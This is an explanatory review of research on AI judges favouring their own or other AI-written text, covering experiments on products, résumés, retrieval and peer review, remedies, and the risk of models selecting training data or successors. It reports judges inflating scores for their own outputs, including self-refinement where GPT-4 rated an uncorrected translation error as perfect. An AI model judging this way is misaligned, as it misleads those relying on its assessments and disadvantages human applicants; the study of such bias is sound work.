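Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from this experiment to find out whether the judges favoured their own text in particular. For each kind of item, the results form a table of five generators by five judges. The analysis resembles Awuni and colleagues' model of family preference:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ · own_ij + error

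Here y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked generator i's text over the human text, and μ is a constant. The term a_i measures how often judges in general pick generator i's text, and b_j measures how often judge j picks AI text from any source. The variable "own" is 1 when judge and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much more often judges pick their own text after accounting for a_i and b_j. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five own-model results minus the average of the other 20. For products, that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

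Across all three kinds of item, the extra support was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each generator's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen assignments gave a value at least as large, so chance could easily explain the result. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

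The shared preference is much larger. All five judges picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, 41 to 59 percentage points more often than human raters did.

Position bias can badly distort individual results. It made Llama seem to disfavour its own product descriptions, which it picked over the human ones only 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than the other judges picked them. Position decided Llama's choice for 72% of these products, against an average of 26% for the other judges. Where the choice stayed the same whichever description came first, Llama picked its own descriptions about as often as the other judges did.

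As with family preference, a model's ability to recognise its own text can't explain a preference for other models' text. Familiarity could explain it, since AI-written text may be predictable to many models, but neither analysis measured perplexity. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to this business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

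### Whether the preference is a bias

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the judges' preference for AI-written text shows bias. The judges may have responded to style without detecting an AI author. The AI texts may also have been more polished, especially where amateurs had written the human versions. And if training teaches models what effective communication looks like, their preference may reflect efficiency instead of prejudice.

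In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues point out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that scientists put considerable effort into abstracts. They used human raters because the AI texts might have been better. They accept that the AI judges may have responded to style, but call this a "halo effect" and still consider it an error, because the style of an advertisement isn't evidence that the product is good. They add that if AI text is more effective only with AI readers, that is the risk they set out to study.

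The reply is more convincing for products than for papers. An abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so its style can be evidence of the paper's quality. The preprint *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) made this point and called the result for papers inconclusive.

Even for products, the experiment doesn't show that the preference leads to bad decisions. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so neither choice could be wrong. The prompt required a choice even if the options were practically identical. AI style may therefore matter only when the options are otherwise equal. A harder test would give the human description to a slightly better or cheaper product, then widen the gap in quality or price until the judge chose that product. The size of that gap would show how much quality or money a buyer would lose because of the preference.

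The human baseline is also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Six people rated each kind of item, so the average depends heavily on who they were. If the raters' individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would have a margin of error of about 16 points. That is about as large as the gaps for papers and films, but far smaller than those for products.

The raters could also answer "no preference". In the preprint, they chose GPT-3.5's product description 94 times, the human one 185 times and "no preference" 42 times. The reported rate of 29% includes the undecided answers in the total, while the models' rates exclude answers without a clear choice. Excluding the undecided answers would raise the raters' rate to 34% for these products, and from 46% to 53% for GPT-3.5's abstracts. The published article still gives 29% for GPT-3.5's products, which suggests that it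 calculates the rate the same way. If so, it overstates the gaps between models and raters by a few points, which matters little for products but could account for much of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

Human raters have biases too. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes several studies in which people preferred AI-generated work. In one, by Porter and Machery (2024), readers liked ChatGPT's poems more than those of real poets, apparently because the AI poems were more straightforward. Subtracting the human rate would understate the bias in models if people also overrate AI prose, and overstate it if they underrate AI prose. The gap for products shows that models and people have different tastes, but determining whose judgment is better would require an independent measure of quality.

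### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the preference in hiring, where it could affect people directly. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The rest of the résumé stayed the same. The prompt set a length of 32 to 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries.

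Each model then judged pairs of summaries without seeing the rest of the résumé, in a random order. It picked the one that presented the candidate's skills and experience better. The basic measure of bias is a difference between two rates:

bias = P(judge picks its own summary) − P(judge picks the other summary)

A bias of 82% therefore means that the judge picks its own summary in 91% of pairs and the other in 9%. After controls for quality, the five largest models had biases against human summaries ranging from 67% to 82% (GPT-4o). Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 11.6%, and Llama 3.2 1B had no significant bias in its own favour. The blog post *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes an earlier abstract that gave the range as 68% to 88%.

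The main control for quality is a regression that adjusts for length, tone, grammar, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Two summaries can match on all of these features even if one leaves out the candidate's main achievement. The AI summaries may have had an advantage because the generator could select the most impressive facts from the whole résumé. In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished the human summary. The preference for the AI version weakened, but for some models it was still above 90% on the basic measure.

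Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people online to compare summaries. Three people judged 30 pairs each for each of six combinations of sources, making 540 judgments in all. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written ones. This is better evidence of bias than the regression, but the sample is small.

Although the paper describes its main result as self-preference, the experiment can't distinguish that from a preference for AI writing over human writing. The judges compared their own summaries with those by humans and other models, but never compared human summaries with another model's. The comparisons between models suggest that which model wrote a summary mattered much less than whether a model or a human wrote it. After the quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over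 GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. With the annotators' verdicts as the standard, none of the three showed significant self-preference against another model.

### The effect on shortlists

To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of screening in each of 24 occupations. Every round had five candidates, each with two résumés, one with the human-written summary and one with the judge's own. The judge chose four of these ten résumés as finalists. A judge with no preference would choose two of each kind on average.

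Résumés with a summary written by the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, when results were averaged over three judges. The effect was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade. If these percentages are ratios of the two shortlisting rates, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences between rates. If it does so here, the AI versions took 2.6 to 3.5 places.

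The simulation probably overstates the effect on real applicants. Each candidate competes with a copy of the same résumé, so qualifications can't give either version an advantage. Real applicants differ in education and experience, which would decide many cases regardless of how the summary was written.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was an instruction to judge only the quality of the content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. The other was a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

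| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but most of its effect could come from adding noise. Suppose the two small models vote at random, and the large judge picks its own summary with probability p. The panel then picks that summary with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Its bias is p − 0.5, half of the judge's bias of 2p − 1. Two random votes would therefore cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%. They would also make the panel worse at picking better candidates, so an employer would need to measure accuracy as well as bias.

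Xu and colleagues designed both remedies to act on self-recognition, but the results don't show that the remedies worked that way. The instruction mentions human and AI authors, not the judge's own writing, so it could equally have reduced a general preference for AI style.

### Search systems

Similar favouritism appears in search systems, which usually don't write text. A neural retriever turns a query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how closely they match the query. According to *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Dai and colleagues were the first to report that common retrievers built on pretrained language models favour AI-generated content, which they called "source bias". This bias could make human writing less visible before any reader or judge compares the texts.

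*Perplexity Trap* attributes source bias to low perplexity, which would extend the familiarity account to retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute that the bias is inherent. They compared human and AI versions of the texts in two datasets, one of scientific claims and one of web search questions. Before training on examples of relevant documents, the retrievers had no uniform preference for AI text. Training on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, consistently moved AI text up the rankings, and training on AI-generated text produced a strong bias.

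*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn this bias from their training data. Some surface features of the texts in that data happen to predict relevance, so the retriever learns to rely on them, and AI text tends to have these features. The bias can therefore arise without the retriever recognising an author, and changing the training data might reduce it.

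Even if a ranking model prefers AI-written passages, the model that reads the results may not. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study in which models favoured their own passages when asked about style, but not when they used passages to answer factual questions. However, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that models relied more on passages they had written than on retrieved ones. A model's own passage usually matches the answer it would give without the passage, so that agreement could explain the greater reliance.

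### Where the preference grows, disappears or reverses

Some later studies find even larger gaps between models and people. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, while a Qwen judge strongly favoured drafts by GPT-5.2. The judge's verdicts on overall usefulness gave human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means a human draft would win fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons with a GPT-5.2 draft. The judge and the generator came from different developers, so this isn't self-preference. Experts are also a better standard of quality than research assistants choosing between advertisements.

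*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for stories. Human raters scored the AI and human stories significantly differently on only two of 11 qualities, and favoured the AI stories on both. The judge model gave every AI story a perfect score on several qualities, including originality, and gave human stories lower and more varied scores.

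Evidence from peer review is mixed. In a simulation reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. These rates alone don't show whether the reviewers overrated the AI-written papers.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted it as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews gave human papers 0.25 points more than human reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. After controlling for the papers' quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak, which explains the larger gap without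 favouritism.

Differences in quality can create an apparent preference for AI writing, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.8 points to any weak paper and 0.1 to any strong one. If 20% of human papers and 75% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average gains are 0.24 and about 0.63 points, almost the same as the measured gains, without any favouritism. This doesn't contradict the product experiment, because most of the actual AI-assisted reviews involved a human reviewer, and the papers may have contained only a little AI text.

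The preference disappeared with literary texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one short story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a competing version of each passage, and 13 models and 556 people judged which version better matched the intended style. Without author labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time and the people 55.3%. By Laurito and colleagues' definition, the models had a slight bias against AI text. However, matching a literary style is a different task from recommending a product, and Queneau's writing is harder to compete with than an online advertisement.

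Labels had a much larger effect. The models chose the AI version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped so that the AI version appeared to be human. The gap was 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 points for people, and it persisted with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A model may therefore favour AI style in unlabelled text and still mark down text labelled as AI-written.

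### Who could lose

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the preference could harm people. In the more cautious scenario, companies and institutions use models to sort through large numbers of applications, offers and proposals, which puts people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help at a disadvantage. The researchers call the price of access a "gate tax" and argue that it also harms those who pay it, because they are paying only to avoid an error in the system. Their results suggest that a cheaper model might not be enough, since the judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 66%.

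In the second, more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account, and their owners keep the best models to themselves. If these agents prefer offers written by other AI systems, they may gradually stop doing business with people. Lost contracts would leave people with less capital and fewer connections, which would make later contracts harder to win.

The burden might also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Human writing can contain signs of the author's class, ethnicity or nationality that AI text lacks. Laurito and colleagues can't tell whether the models reacted to such signs or to human prose in general. If they reacted to the signs, the people most exposed to the bias may also be the least able to afford a model.

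Xu and colleagues add that employers could also lose, because they would overlook qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Over repeated rounds of hiring, applicants might all adopt the style of the dominant model. Xu and colleagues recommend that employers disclose when they use AI to screen résumés, and that outside audits include tests for this bias.

They also warn that applicants could be at a disadvantage if they use a different model from the employer's, but the evidence for this is weaker. The judges in the product experiment had nearly the same preferences, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's résumé summaries to its own. If that pattern holds for current models, most of the disadvantage would fall on people who don't use a model.

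## Which remedies reduce the bias, and what they show about its cause

Each explanation of self-preference predicts that a different remedy will work. If judges favour text because they recognise it as their own, hiding the author should help. If they favour familiar text, using judges from other model families should help. If they judge hard questions badly, improving their judgment on those questions should help. But most remedies change several things at once, so a successful remedy is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem.

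A remedy can also lower a measured rate without reducing self-preference. For example, the harmful rate falls whenever a judge gets better at spotting wrong answers, whoever wrote them. A stricter check is whether the remedy reduces the surplus in the proxy test, which compares a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other models' wrong answers.

### Hiding the author

Removing authors' names is easy, and it prevents the effects that those names had on judges in experiments that showed them. But most of the evidence for self-preference comes from tests that already omit names, so hiding the author in those tests requires changing the text itself.

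Mahbub and Feng tried this by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their set-up on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and added the proxy test. A program can read the chosen option from each answer, so the gold label doesn't depend on the wording.

Of the three judges, only Llama 4 Scout had a surplus, of 5.8 to 8.0 points across four opponents. The other two had none, so fewer votes for themselves after an edit would not be evidence of reduced self-preference. The results give one figure per judge and opponent, with no separate figures for edited answers, so they don't show how much of Scout's surplus depends on wording.

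Even if replacing words with synonyms clearly reduced self-preference, that would not establish recognition as the cause. A synonym often makes a text less predictable as well as harder to recognise. In the earlier example, changing "rose sharply" to "climbed steeply" doubled the perplexity. The familiarity account therefore also predicts that synonyms reduce self-preference. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need two edited versions of a text that are equally predictable to the judge, where the judge still identifies only one as its own.

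Paraphrasing removes more of the original style. If the judge paraphrases both answers, both become familiar to it, and if a third model does, both take on that model's style. Either way, paraphrasing may remove a good explanation or introduce an error. It also keeps the answer's conclusion, so a judge that repeats its original mistake while grading will still agree with its own answer.

### Changing the judge's internal state

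Activation steering changes the judge instead of the text. While the judge reads the answers, software changes its internal state h by a fixed pattern v:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. A common way to find v is to average the model's internal states over examples of a behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues applied steering to self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025).

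The pattern depends on which examples researchers choose. In the proxy test on MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B gave substantial support to other models' wrong answers as well as to its own. If researchers collect every case in which Qwen supports its own wrong answer, in many of them it would have supported any wrong answer. The pattern may then capture uncertainty about hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) warn that remedies built without controlling for this may target the wrong cause, and they suggest using controlled measurements to choose the training examples.

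Steering can also reduce a judge's support for its own right answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when that answer is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. If steering lowers the log-odds of its own answer by 2 in every comparison, these probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.35. Harmful self-preference falls by 45 percentage points. But if the judge's own answer is right in 90% of pairs, the average probability it gives to the right answer also falls, from 0.88 to 0.71. Researchers who test steering therefore have to report harmful and legitimate self-preference separately.

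Steering can support the recognition account only if researchers derive the steering pattern from the judge's claims of authorship, because a pattern derived from biased votes could reduce the bias without being related to recognition.

### Judges from other families

A judge from a different model family did not write the text and usually finds it harder to predict. It should therefore be fairer under both the recognition and the familiarity accounts, so finding that it is fairer doesn't show which account is correct.

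In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed using several different models as judges. Awuni and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that a diverse jury can outperform a single judge. They also cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) as evidence that correlated errors make a panel less diverse than it looks.

A standard formula shows how much correlation matters. If n judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as this number of independent judges would:

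effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9 / 4.52). Adding more judges of the same kind would help little. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem could grow.

Awuni and colleagues measured how much the choice of panel matters by comparing various panels with a balanced one that had one judge from each of their four open model families. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Qwen as judge changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma changed 58.3%. The Gemma figure probably reflects position bias more than family preference, because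 they estimate that Gemma picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

The 18.5% is not the share of outcomes that a balanced panel corrects, because any two panels will disagree on some close pairs and the balanced panel is a weak standard. On the pairs where the two human annotators agreed, the model panel matched their verdict 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

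Adding unrelated judges dilutes family preference without removing it. The average family lift was 6.7 points, so a related judge with one of four votes would add about 1.7 points to a candidate's average support. That could still matter on a leaderboard. In a snapshot of the top ten systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, the median gap between adjacent systems was 1.09 points, although win rate is a different measure from average support.

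Including one judge from each candidate's family doesn't fully solve this either, because some families favour themselves more than others. On a panel of four, Gemma's lift of 8.4 points would shrink to 2.1 points and Llama's lift of 3.4 points to 0.9. A candidate whose family has no judge would gain nothing. A stricter rule would exclude from each comparison any judge related to either candidate, which would leave two of the four judges. No choice of judge families reduces a preference that all the judges share, such as the preference for AI-written product descriptions.

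### Reasoning before the verdict

If self-preference comes from poor judging, a judge that works through the problem first should show less of it. Chen and colleagues tested this with five Llama and Qwen judges under three conditions. In the first, the judge gave only its verdict. In the second, it reasoned step by step before giving one. In the third, a reasoning model built on the same kind of base model wrote a much longer analysis. These reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its outputs.

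The table gives averages over the five judges, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The harmful rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own wrong answer over a right one.

| Task | Harmful rate, verdict only | Harmful rate, step-by-step reasoning | Harmful rate, reasoning model | Tokens, step-by-step | Tokens, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% | 157 | 981 |
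| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% | 170 | 479 |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% | 281 | 1,348 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate for every judge on every task, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate on MMLU fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. The comparison with the reasoning models is harder to interpret because they are different models that wrote their own answers, and their wrong answers may have been easier or harder to detect.

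A judge with a lower harmful rate accepts fewer of its own errors, but it may still accept them more often than it accepts other models' errors. When Roytburg and colleagues added the proxy test, the benefit of reasoning became inconsistent. They report that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in Qwen judges and, overall, on MMLU. The table shows four of their judges on MATH500, and each cell gives the result without reasoning and then with it.

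| Judge | Support for own wrong answers | Support for other models' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% → 16.2% | 37.6% → 23.5% | −4.7 → −7.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% → 29.4% | 25.2% → 25.0% | −3.8 → 4.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% → 46.6% | 40.3% → 27.7% | 9.4 → 18.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.7% → 45.9% | 38.5% → 27.5% | −2.8 → 18.4 points |

With reasoning, both Qwen judges gave much less support to other models' wrong answers but not to their own, possibly because a judge that solves the problem again repeats its mistake and then sides with the answer that contains it. If uncertainty were the only cause, reasoning should have reduced support for both kinds of wrong answer by similar amounts.

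These changes are imprecise estimates of the effect of reasoning. The number of examples rose from 29 to 148 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 28 to 122 for Qwen 2.5 14B, so the two conditions cover different sets of answers. Llama 3.3 70B's surplus with reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

The two papers also count inconsistent verdicts differently, which could explain why Qwen 2.5 7B's harmful rate with reasoning is 19.3% in one and 46.6% in the other. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in both orders in 19% of pairs, picks the other answer in both orders in 26%, and contradicts itself in 55%. Chen and colleagues treat the contradictions as ties, which gives a harmful rate of 19%. Roytburg and colleagues average over the two orders, which counts each contradiction as half a vote for the judge's own answer and gives 46.5%. Reasoning could therefore lower Chen and colleagues'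 rate by making the judge contradict itself more often.

Yang and colleagues used output pairs of about equal quality and also found no reliable benefit from asking the judge for an explanation first. Among four judges with strong self-preference, this sometimes increased the bias slightly.

### Larger judges

Chen and colleagues also recommend using more capable judges, testing a model's own performance on a task before using it as a judge, and sending each question to the model that is best in that field. The reason is that a more accurate judge has fewer wrong answers of its own to favor.

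A larger judge makes far fewer errors in which it supports its own wrong answer, but a larger share of them is specific to its own answers. On MMLU, Roytburg and colleagues had 173 examples of wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 50 from the 72B model. The judges' average support for their own wrong answers was 53.9% and 62.0%, equivalent to 93 and 31 votes. By the proxy test, only about 5 of the smaller judge's 93 votes were specific to its own answers, compared with about 10 of the larger judge's 31.

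### Five comparisons instead of one verdict

Yang and colleagues tried to stop a general impression from deciding the whole verdict. Their judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and has to pick a winner each time. The answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall. They showed the judge each pair in both orders.

The researchers tested the method on the four judges with the strongest self-preference among their 20 models. The bias fell in all four, by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, still just above their limit of 0.08 for an objective judge.

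LongCat accounts for much of the average. The other three judges' bias fell by an average of about 19% if 31.5% is the mean of the four percentage reductions, but by only about 10% if 31.5% is the reduction in the mean bias. The study did not report results for judges that disfavour their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unknown whether the method helps them.

It's also unclear which change produced the improvement. The paper describes the baseline as pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the same five qualities. If so, the new method both replaces scoring with comparison and requires a separate choice for each quality. But the baseline values match the biases measured earlier in the paper with a pairwise prompt, which suggests that the judges were already comparing answers. Testing all four combinations (scoring or comparing, with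 one overall verdict or five separate ones) would show which change matters.

The bias score could also move closer to zero because a judge contradicts itself more often when the order of the answers changes. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at picking the better answer when the difference in quality was large, but that check doesn't cover pairs of equal quality, where contradictions are most likely. Reporting the share of consistent choices that went to the judge's own answers would show whether self-preference itself had weakened.

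If the improvement is real, it suggests that self-preference depends partly on the judge's general impression of an answer, which could come from recognition, familiarity or a preference for a certain style. Judging criteria separately doesn't guarantee fairness, though, since GPT-5 was lenient towards its own faulty programs even when it judged one test at a time.

### The cost of swapping the order

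Nearly all of these experiments show the judge each pair in both orders. This discards information when the two verdicts conflict. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, they conflicted for 55.4% of the pairs, all of which became ties.

Requiring the same verdict in both orders more than doubles the number of judgments needed. The 9,312 judgments covered 4,656 pairs, of which about 2,080 had the same verdict in both orders, so each consistent verdict took about 4.5 judgments.

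The reversal rate can also show whether the problem is random noise. Suppose a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently in each order. It will then contradict itself with this probability:

P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p)

Random noise alone can't make a judge reverse more than 50% of its choices when the two answers are swapped. But a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q will reverse its choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is above 50% unless q is exactly 0.5. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its choices and Yi 53.4%, so simple noise can't explain their results. The rates for Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below 50%, so they could come from random noise or from a milder position bias that doesn't override the content.

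When a judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders keeps some of the information lost by recording a tie. Replacing a judge with a very high reversal rate is probably better than running it on more pairs.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Procedure | Measured effect | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the answers | In the repeat with the proxy test, only one of three judges had a surplus to remove | An editing step for every answer | Edits can change quality; the judge may still repeat its own mistake |
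| Steering | Change the judge's internal state along a fixed pattern | The proxy-test results do not cover it | Access to the model's internals, plus suitable examples | Can also reduce support for right answers |
| Mixed panel | Use judges from several families | A related judge on the panel changes 18.5% of outcomes | One set of judgments per judge | Shared errors and shared tastes remain |
| Reasoning first | The judge explains before its verdict | Average harmful rate falls by 12 to 21 points; inconsistent under the proxy test | About 160 to 280 extra tokens per verdict | Surplus rose in Qwen judges |
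| Larger judge | Choose a model that is good at the task | Fewer wrong answers to defend | More compute | The remaining errors show more self-preference |
| Five comparisons | Pick a winner on each quality, then take the majority | Bias falls by 31.5% on average in four judges | Longer verdicts | Three of the four judges improved much less than LongCat |
| Order swapping | Judge each pair in both orders | Cancels a constant position bias | Twice the judgments; 55.4% of pairs became ties | Does not act on self-preference |

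For open-ended tasks, the evidence best supports hiding names, using both orders and choosing judges from families unrelated to the candidates. These measures address different problems and don't interfere with one another. Adding the five comparisons is reasonable for a judge known to prefer its own answers, if a small trial shows that they help that judge.

For tasks with checkable answers, automatic tests should replace the judge's verdict wherever they exist. Where they don't, giving the judge a reference answer addresses poor judging more directly than reasoning alone. In the MT-Bench study, this sharply reduced the number of wrong mathematics answers that GPT-4 accepted. Reasoning still improves accuracy enough to justify the modest extra computation, but a model that reasons before judging its own work should be given a proxy test on that task.

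It is unknown whether the gains add up when these approaches are combined. Chen et al., Yang et al. and Awuni et al. each combined one approach with order swapping, but none tested reasoning, separate comparisons and a mixed panel together.

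## What follows when a model chooses designs, training data or successors

A biased judge on a leaderboard produces a wrong ranking, which people can correct later. When the same judge decides which draft, training example or model to keep, its bias changes what is available for the next decision. Developers already give models part of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and leading it doesn't necessarily include choosing a successor. The figure also relies on ratings that Anthropic's own models gave to their family's work.

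### When a bias changes the result

A small bias matters mainly when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose a judge favors related candidates, which could be its own outputs, models trained on them or models from its family, and picks them 55% of the time when both candidates in a pair are equally good. On the logistic scale behind the DBG score, this bias adds 0.2 to the log-odds of picking the related candidate. If related candidates are clearly worse and a fair judge would pick them in 30% of pairs, the biased judge picks them in 34%. The bias gives them a majority only if a fair judge would pick them more than 45% of the time.

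The effect of a judge's bias also depends on how much the judge decides. When an automatic test checks the outputs, the bias can affect only questions the test doesn't settle, such as which of two working programs is easier to maintain.

Repetition can turn a small bias into a large effect. A single choice between near-equal candidates matters little, but if the winners supply the candidates for the next round, small advantages accumulate.

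### An illustration of repeated selection

In a hypothetical example, a large pool contains equally good candidates, some of which resemble the judge. In each round, a program draws candidates in random pairs, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the program copies the winners to fill the next pool.

Let x be the share of own-kind candidates and q the probability that the judge picks the own-kind candidate in a mixed pair. Two own-kind candidates meet with probability x², and one of them must win. A mixed pair occurs with probability 2x(1 − x). The share in the next round is therefore:

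x² + 2x(1 − x)q = x + x(1 − x)(2q − 1)

With x = 0.5 and q = 0.55, the next share is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.525. The share reaches about 62% after five rounds, 73% after ten and more than 99% after 50.

A value of 0.55 is realistic for family preference. Judges in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues gave their own family an average support of 0.551. For equally strong families, the results imply a q of about 0.53 for Llama to 0.56 for Gemma, which would give shares of 63% to 78% after ten rounds.

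The result assumes that the two kinds are equally good, copies are exact, the pool is large, and the same judge keeps the same bias throughout. If the judge disfavoured its own kind, as some do, that kind's share would fall instead. With q = 0.45, it falls to 27% in ten rounds. In a small pool, chance alone could eliminate either kind.

The result also changes if the program draws a new judge from the pool for every pair. If each kind favours itself equally and makes up half the pool, the two biases cancel out and the shares stay the same. If one kind starts ahead, it extends its lead. For example, a kind that starts at 60% of the pool grows to 66% in ten rounds.

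An objective test weakens the process because the judge's bias then affects only the pairs that the test doesn't decide. If the test decides a share t of the mixed pairs and each kind wins half of those, the term 2q − 1 shrinks to (1 − t)(2q − 1). With a test that decides 80% of the mixed pairs, the own-kind share after ten rounds is 55% instead of 73%. A test can also make the own-kind share fall. If it decides half of the mixed pairs and own-kind candidates, being slightly worse, lose 60% of those, they win 47.5% of mixed pairs overall. Their share then falls to 38% in ten rounds, even though the judge still favours them.

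*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a process of this kind, in which an AI agent developed models that label images of the Earth's surface, starting from six labelled images. A sealed program scored each model by how well its labelled areas overlapped with the true ones, so the agent's judgement of its own models did not decide which one to keep. In each of eight generations, the best system so far labelled the data for training the next model. The score rose in every generation, from 56.7 to 61.9, and the gains carried over to data that the agent never accessed.

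If a developer compares many candidates on the same test data, some will win by luck, and the test can lose its value. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) derives conditions that limit these false selections, including fresh comparisons between the old and new systems and an allowance for differences between the test and real use. If the only evidence that a model is a reliable judge is the data it used to select its successors, these conditions do not validate it, and it needs a separate check.

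### Judging one's own revisions

The earliest of the experiments on repeated choice, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), studied self-refinement of text, in which a model lists the errors in its own answer and rewrites it. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. The model kept a rewrite only if it scored the rewrite higher than the current version. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

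The study defined self-bias as the model's average score for its own translations minus the score from an outside measure, usually an automatic comparison with a reference translation. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before refinement | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
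| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The human scores for the translations did not measurably improve, although the translations became more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. After two rewrites, the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's score for its own translation had risen from −11 to 0.

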